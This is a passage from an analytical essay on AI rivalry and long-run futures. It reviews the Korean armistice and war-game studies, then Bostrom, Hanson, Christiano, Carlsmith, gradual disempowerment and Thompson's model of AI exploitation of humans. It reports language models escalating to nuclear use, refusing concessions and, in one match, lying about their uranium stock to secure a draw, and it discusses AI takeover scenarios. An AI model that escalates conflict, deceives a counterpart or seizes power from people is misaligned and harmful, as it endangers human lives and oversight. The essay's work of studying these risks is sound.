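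The Korean truce has lasted without friendship or a shared view of the future, and despite many violations. North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968. In 2010, a South Korean ship sank, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo. Later that year, North Korea shelled a South Korean island. If either side had followed the rule of permanent hostility after a single breach, the truce would have ended decades ago. Their limited responses are closer to the milder rule that allows rivals to return to a truce.

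Some parts of the agreement failed quickly. It banned both sides from bringing in new kinds of weapons, but the American-led command renounced this clause in 1957, accusing North Korea of violating it. The United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea the following year. Weapons are much easier to hide than an army crossing a buffer zone, and the ban also restricted the forces each side relied on for its safety.

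The Korean War has not restarted, even though South Korea's economy has grown to more than fifty times the size of North Korea's. North Korea can bombard Seoul with artillery and has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, so it can still inflict unacceptable losses on an invader.

The Korean armistice is weaker evidence for peace without a higher authority, because the United States and China are far stronger than either Korea and both had reasons to prevent another war. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the armistice and wanted to keep fighting. The United States persuaded him to tolerate it by offering a defence treaty and aid. If the most powerful actors in the world made a truce, they would have no such patrons to restrain them.

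The Korean truce is also expensive. American government estimates have put North Korea's military spending at around a fifth to a quarter of its economic output. The truce has lasted seventy-three years, but most of the people living under it have never known a secure peace.

### What happens when language models play the rivals?

Human leaders made all the decisions in these cases, and AIs may not share the feelings that restrained those leaders. Researchers have therefore begun running war games between language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

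An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no recent conflict. The researchers ran ten games for each model and starting situation, 150 in all.

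All five models built up their military forces in every situation, even though disarming would have brought benefits such as greater political stability. None showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate over the course of the games. In games that began without a conflict, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose no nuclear strikes. Strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and 7% of those chosen by GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In explaining one strike, GPT-4-Base wrote "Let's use it" after noting that its country had nuclear weapons.

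So the training that makes a model suitable for the public seems to matter a great deal. But the researchers had described some of the countries as wanting to change the world order, so even the games without a recent conflict contained conflicting goals. They also measured escalation but did not count lasting settlements. They suggested that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing, which covers how conflicts grow more than how they calm down.

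### Do newer models show more restraint?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play leaders in a nuclear crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the game's random accidents turned a lesser escalation by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

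Threats were not very effective. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Two copies of Claude generally believed each other's threats, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. This is only one game, but it is a reason to doubt that AIs would keep the peace simply because they could read each other's intentions.

GPT-5.2 was more aggressive when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A safety test without time pressure might therefore have been misleading about how it would behave in a crisis.

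The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 came closest to a truce. Neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory.

Payne's results are alarming, but they can't show that such models are unable to make peace, because the rules strongly favoured escalation. Territory generally went to the side that escalated more, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A game could end through conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but the models couldn't end it by agreeing on how to divide the territory. Some scenarios also included a warning that a model's opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledged that 21 games were too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings.

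### Do models keep a simple truce?

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing. Mutual peace was the next best result, followed by mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing was the worst. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 320 games, 80 of each of the four versions.

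| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first round | Wars in which more than one player attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

Knowing when the game would end had the same effect as knowing which exchange would be the last in Salib and Goldstein's trading game. Several models explicitly reasoned backwards from the last round to the first.

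A third player made war more likely, perhaps mostly because one more player could attack. If players in the two-player games attacked independently and were equally likely to do so, each had about a 41% chance of attacking. Three such players would start a war in about 79% of games, close to the 81.3% that Chupilkin found. Claude Sonnet is an exception. It never attacked in the ordinary two-player games, but 30% of its three-player games ended in war, so the third player seems to have made it more suspicious.

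Allowing messages appears to have reduced the number of wars even before players had read any. Nearly all the wars began in the first round, and players saw each message only in the round after it was sent. Yet first-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when messages were available. Players may have thought the game more worth continuing because they expected to be able to communicate. In later rounds, some players used messages to build trust, and GPT-5 proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance.

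Across all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Claude Sonnet's. Whether a group of AIs could keep a truce may therefore depend heavily on which AIs are in it.

The games that avoided war ended after ten rounds, which is too short to show whether the truces would have lasted. Any attack also ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate later. The experiment did not test truces that rely on punishing a breach.

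### Do models ever settle?

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), fifteen AI models played 54 matches on a small map, gathering resources, building armies and racing to launch a nuclear weapon. They could also message each other and propose a ceasefire or a permanent peace. A nuclear strike ended 46 of the 54 matches (85%), and 78% of the 36 matches played under more consistent rules.

The models made 14 offers of peace and accepted only one, and they accepted 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires. The scoring can explain these refusals without a strong preference for war. A win earned three points, peace one and a defeat none. Two evenly matched players could each expect about 1.5 points from fighting to the end, so both did better to refuse peace. A player gained by accepting only if it thought its chance of winning was below one in three. In Fearon's terms, equals had no bargaining range, because peace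 was worth less to them in total than war.

A ceasefire was also risky to accept. It stopped ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, so a player that accepted might only have given its rival time to finish a bomb.

The one peace agreement depended on a bluff, even though private information can cause wars. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch, when it had only 24. GLM 5.2 had 11 and could not check the claim, so it accepted a draw. Without the draw, it probably would have lost, since its rival needed only one more unit.

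In every match that ended with a nuclear strike, only the winner launched. Ricci warned against treating this as a failure of deterrence. The loser didn't know a weapon was coming and couldn't respond after it arrived, so the players never had a true second-strike force. The rules also changed during the study, and the models did not all play the same opponents.

It is unclear how far these results reflect the models' own tendencies. Winning and losing have no consequences for them outside the game, and their training on human writing may lead them to imitate what they have read about crises. But they don't simply behave like human experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.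 It also notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and raises the question of whether another language could make models more restrained.

A better test of a permanent truce would give the players something to lose from fighting, a way to retaliate and terms they could verify. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) begins to broaden testing by covering arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation.

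## Could a lasting truce still destroy what we value?

A war game counts as peaceful if nobody attacks, but a truce can be the best deal available to its parties and still turn out badly for people. Competition between the parties may erode what we value even if they never fight. Or the parties may be AIs that keep the peace among themselves and have no reason to leave humans anything.

### How could competition without war destroy values?

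Bostrom described the danger of value erosion in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that can copy and redesign themselves, with nobody regulating what they become. Some spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship or art. Others put everything into surviving and multiplying. If art and friendship stop being useful, the minds that care about them will become a smaller share of the population, even if nobody attacks them.

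In one of Bostrom's scenarios, human minds run as software and buy services from specialised modules. A mind that can hire a better arithmetic module has no practical reason to do its own sums, and the same may later apply to language, planning and personal decisions. Some minds may prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they will be less efficient. The economy could become immensely complex yet contain no conscious beings. In another scenario, the workers are conscious but do dull work without breaks because rest is no longer profitable.

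Evolution produced humour, music and play, but it could also eliminate them. Bostrom suggested that many such habits are partly displays, which advertise a healthy and capable mind because they are hard to fake. Minds that could inspect each other's abilities directly would not need these displays.

Suppose two groups of equal size live at peace. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 5% a year. The other reinvests nine tenths of what it could, spends the rest on music and leisure, and grows by 4.5%. After 500 years the second group has about 8% of their combined total, and after 1,000 years less than 1%.

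They are still far richer than when they started, so the smaller share does not harm them by itself. It would harm them if the other group became strong enough to end the stalemate, or claimed everything that neither yet owned. Competition within their own group is also a danger, because members who skip the music will gradually gain influence over those who don't.

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton that changes incentives, for example by taxing minds that only multiply and supporting those that do something worthwhile. It would also have to keep its own members from evolving into something that overthrows it. Keeping the peace requires much less, and a joint enforcer that only prevented war would not stop the erosion of value.

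### Why might colonists burn the cosmic commons?

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how competition might affect the settlement of space. In his model, colonists travel between stars in vessels he called seeds. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because nobody enforces property rights ahead of the frontier. Each colony grows for a while and then launches more seeds. Colonists, or eventually their descendants, want different things, and every colony can act on its own preferences.

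A colony that pauses to enjoy its star falls behind. Eventually, the colonists at the leading edge are all descended from those who moved as fast as they could without dying out, even if most of the original colonists had gentler plans.

At this speed, an average of only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony, so nearly everything the colony puts into seeds is lost on the way. Colonists would also devote enormous resources to tougher seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has a one-in-a-million chance, and one that can penetrate four times as far has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

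The process doesn't require anyone to attack anyone else. Hanson compared it to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

Rivals could extend their truce to cover unclaimed stars, but they might struggle to enforce it. Wei Dai raised the question with Hanson in March 1998, and Hanson answered that colonists would already be travelling at the fastest speed they could sustain. The resources needed to catch somebody who slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with the lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants behave on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Rivals would probably do best to agree on who gets what before any of them leaves.

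### Can patient rivals keep their values?

A far-sighted power might avoid value erosion by competing as hard as anyone now and pursuing its values later. One reply to Hanson describes two neighbouring civilisations, the first wanting to fill the universe with happy lives and the second wanting only to expand. The first can send out probes as fast as its rival's, with instructions to start creating happy lives once they reach the most distant galaxies they can.

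These instructions would take up very little room compared with the huge store of technical knowledge a probe already has to carry, so adding them might slow it by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall behind its rival by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than chance differences between journeys.

The reply depends on the universe offering only limited room for expansion. Distant galaxies are receding, so colonists can reach only those within some billions of light-years. As the reachable space runs out, the patient civilisation can stop wasting fuel on small gains in speed and keep its last stars for better uses. If the race instead continued for a trillion trillion light-years, being even a trillionth slower would be a severe disadvantage.

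A commenter who broadly agreed pointed out that this takes great foresight and self-control, which may be easier for a machine than for a person. Another critic disputed that settlers keep a star once they have settled it. If others can seize it, the patient civilisation can never safely stop competing. A lasting truce would help, because a power that expects its neighbours to respect its territory can turn to other things.

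### What does it cost to keep successors loyal?

The more serious difficulty is that the power competing now may not be the one that uses what it gains, because by then it will have redesigned itself many times or handed its work to successors. A power with particular values has to check that each successor shares them, so a rival that is content for any successor of its own to prosper can grow faster by skipping most of the checks.

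Suppose that checking reduces a power's growth in each generation by a fixed share. The table shows how its resources would eventually compare with those of a rival that never checks.

| Cost of checking per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| One part in a million | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

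So whether patience works depends on how much each generation must give up to stay loyal and how many generations must do so. Machines can copy their instructions almost perfectly, which suggests that loyalty requires little sacrifice. But copying a program exactly is much easier than designing a cleverer one with the same values, and powers in a race will need cleverer ones.

Selection could have few generations to work on. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars, which take many generations, with long-range settlement that takes only a few. But on Earth, AIs might redesign themselves so often that there would be thousands of generations in a century.

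One writer thinks there is at least a 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely. The writer's evidence is that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that try hardest to stop their members from changing. This is suggestive, but those societies also differ from others in wealth, trade and much else.

The same writer draws some comfort from this. A machine that cares only about paperclips would have to make sure that every successor did too, so competition would also work against fanatics. The writer guesses that a world of evolving AIs would be about a tenth as good as one where humans stayed in control, which is still much better than a world of paperclips.

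Others doubt that evolution works against human values. On one account, it favours only agents that are patient and want resources, and it may remove some selfish desires while leaving people's hopes for distant generations intact. The reply was that an undirected process can still destroy what we value, since one that doesn't select for friendship is unlikely to preserve it by accident.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

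AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a general case for patience, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people could have their own AIs copy any strategy that an AI with alien goals and similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-run future. People would then end up with a similar amount of flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they turn out to want.

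The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

If the assumption held exactly and people began with 90% of the world's resources, they would keep about 90% of the influence, even against rivals that cared only about winning. They would not need a singleton to protect their values. Christiano offered the assumption as a rough approximation, and it can fail in several ways.

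People can copy an AI's strategy only if they have equally capable AIs that actually work for them. People also want to live well now, while a rival that cares only about the far future can save all its resources. And because people have bodies, an AI that poisoned the air would hurt them much more than itself, and they could gain nothing by copying it.

One critic saw a conflict between obeying an owner's immediate wishes and competing as well as possible. The reply was that the owner could ask the AI to make money and to make sure the owner stays in control of it, instead of giving detailed orders like "start a car company". This helps only if the owner can tell whether the AI has kept them in control.

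Some people take the strategy-stealing assumption to mean that things will turn out well, which goes further than Christiano's claim. People could keep all their influence and use it badly. Copying a winning strategy also doesn't help anyone who starts with very little, since a tiny fraction of the world's resources would remain a tiny fraction.

### What is a truce worth to someone outside it?

Suppose again that two equal powers would destroy a fifth of the prize by fighting, so that war is worth 0.4 to each. Keeping the truce wastes a share *w* of everything on defence. The truce is then worth

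0.5 × (1 − *w*)

to each power, which is more than 0.4 only while *w* is below 0.2. This assumes that the winner of a war would no longer need defences. The table adds what each outcome is worth to an outsider whose aims neither power shares.

| Outcome | Worth to each power, on average | Worth to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Truce with no spending on defence | 0.50 | 0 |
| Truce that wastes a tenth | 0.45 | 0 |
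| Truce that wastes half | 0.25 | 0 |
| War | 0.40 | 0 |
| Either power becomes a singleton without a war, with equal chances | 0.50 | 0 |
| A singleton that shares the outsider's aims | 0 | 1 |

The powers have good reason to care about the difference between 0.45 and 0.4, but the outsider may not, because a universe of paperclips and pencils is no better for people than one of paperclips alone. If humans are outside the bargain, the fact that AIs would prefer a truce to war does not mean that humans should welcome one.

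If the powers care about people even a little, how much they waste matters to humans too. Suppose each power would leave humans 1% of whatever it held. A truce that wasted a tenth of the prize would leave humans 0.9% of it, and a war that wasted a fifth would leave them 0.8%. Humans, like the powers, would prefer the truce because it wastes less, but they would gain far more from persuading the powers to double the 1% than from preventing the war. War could also kill people who would have survived under a truce.

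### Would several AIs protect human values better than one?

Many people feel that several AIs with different goals would be safer than one, even if none of them had quite the right values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this intuition and could not find a very strong argument for it.

He started from value fragility, the claim that if one agent intensely optimises the future for its own values, the result will be worth little to an agent whose values differ even slightly. He then asked whether the claim holds when many agents shape the future and none has your exact values. If they merge their goals and act as one, it seems to still hold. If they divide the universe instead, one may fill its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, and someone who wants none of these gains nothing from the variety.

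One hope is that at least one of many AIs will happen to share human values. Carlsmith replied that this changes the case instead of answering it, and that an exact match might be unlikely even among many. Another hope is that rivals would hold each other back, so that none could push its goals to the extreme. He had trouble finding a convincing example of this, because each AI would still do the most it could with what it had.

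He took more seriously the idea that agents in constant friction with each other might create something healthier than agents each keeping to their own territory. Nobody has clearly explained why the result would be better by an outsider's standards, but he thought the question deserved more work.

Value fragility is itself uncertain. Carlsmith noted that paperclips are an extreme example, and that an AI trained to be helpful and honest might end up with only slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty. An AI might also get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources. It could then leave a great deal to others while giving up almost nothing it wants, which would make it much better to live alongside than an AI that wants only paperclips.

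If value fragility is true, an AI would find a future run by humans about as worthless as humans would find one run by the AI. Nearly everything each side values would then depend on winning, which would make a truce less stable. Carlsmith suggested that credible commitments to share power could make the conflict less severe. An AI would also have less to gain from a takeover if it had to share the spoils with many others.

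### Could people lose their place gradually?

Only humans are parties to the bargain today, because people run the states and companies that control the most powerful AIs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI seizes it and there is no single breakthrough.

Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. People may also find it harder to correct this with their votes and money, because AIs will increasingly shape the laws and information that people rely on.

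*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the process, in which no single agent plans the outcome. Companies widely adopt capable AIs, the AIs displace people from paid jobs, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

A truce between rival states could speed up the process. Suppose two states start out equal, but one keeps people in charge of its economy and therefore grows 2% a year more slowly. After 35 years, it will be only about half as strong as its rival. By the contest formula used earlier, with *m* = 2, its chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 20%. It can accept worse and worse terms or hand over as much to AIs as its rival has. Trying to preserve the stalemate then pushes both states to make their own citizens unnecessary.

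Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take major efforts, including international coordination. Rivals might agree to limit how far AIs replace people, but such a limit would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because the evidence would be spread across millions of ordinary business decisions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair point, since a war, a crash or a deliberate pause could give people time to notice what they were losing. But people who already depend on AIs for their income and defence may be unable to reverse course even then.

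### Could rivalry between AIs restrain them?

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that competition between AIs could protect people even if the AIs give no weight to human welfare and are too strong for any government to punish.

In his model, each AI controls its own area and cannot take anything from its rivals. It wants something that humans produce, such as zinc, and each period it can trade for it, steal all of it, or steal part of it. The AI gains least from trade, so it never trades. If it steals everything, people permanently move some of their production to a rival's area.

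Let *S* be what the AI gets by stealing everything once, *T* what it gets each period by skimming, and *s* what it gets each period after people have fled. With a discount factor δ, it prefers to skim when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, then δ must be at least 0.5. If people can take little with them, so that *s* is 5, δ must be at least 0.8. Thompson expects AIs to be patient, because they can make backups and have no natural lifespan.

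People may have nowhere to flee, either because one AI dominates or because the AIs collude. Even then, he argues, a patient AI would tax people instead of taking everything, since people who lose all they make will stop making much. The condition is the same inequality. In the model, then, an AI that is patient enough restrains itself with or without rivals, and the chance to flee matters most when the AI is not patient enough.

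Thompson then considers an AI that deals with humans only once. The AI cannot steal goods that do not yet exist, so people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance. If trade is worth 4 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 3, it will pay as long as it values next period's goods at three-quarters or more of today's. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

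Skimming must also bring the AI more than it could get from people's land and energy after driving them out, a condition Thompson builds into his payoffs. If the AI could run the zinc mines itself and earn 7 each period, *s* would be larger than *T*, and no amount of patience would save the people living there. Thompson answers that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some work. As Salib and Goldstein granted, though, this might not save them from an AI that is short of energy. Thompson also suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to stop harming them by accident, but it is hard to see what they would offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

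A successful truce could also stop people from escaping one AI by fleeing to the other. Two AIs that trusted each other enough to keep a permanent peace could presumably agree to send back anyone who fled. Egypt and the Hittites agreed to return each other's fugitives in one of the oldest surviving peace treaties, made around 1259 BC, although the treaty also protected those returned from punishment. If the AIs merged, people would have nowhere else to go.

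Even where the model works, it guarantees very little. Thompson grants that an AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would still feed, educate and heal them if this raised their output. People would survive under such an owner, but human values would hardly have won.

### Is a bad singleton worse?

Creating a singleton to stop the competition would also be risky. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and a bad one might be impossible to remove.

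In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if only one country remained. He admitted that these were guesses, but he had reasons for the difference. Totalitarian states have tended to soften when their founders died, and when later leaders could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and an AI ruler would not have to die.

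Suppose that any power has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a tyranny. With a singleton, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under tyranny permanently. With ten equal and independent powers, on average a tenth of all people would still live under tyranny, and there is about a 65% chance that at least one power becomes a tyranny. But the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, so people would almost certainly have somewhere to escape to and learn from. If all ten powers ran AIs trained in the same way, the AIs might share the same faults, which would make this protection much weaker.

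Whether many powers are better than a singleton therefore depends on how likely the singleton is to be good, and on how much would survive without one. Suppose that powers whose aims you share would hold half of a divided world, defence would waste a fifth of their resources, and value erosion would take half of what remained. The divided world would then be worth

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

of a perfect one. If a good singleton is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, you should prefer a singleton only if it has more than a 20% chance of being good. If a bad one would be as terrible as a good one would be wonderful, the chance would have to be above 60%.
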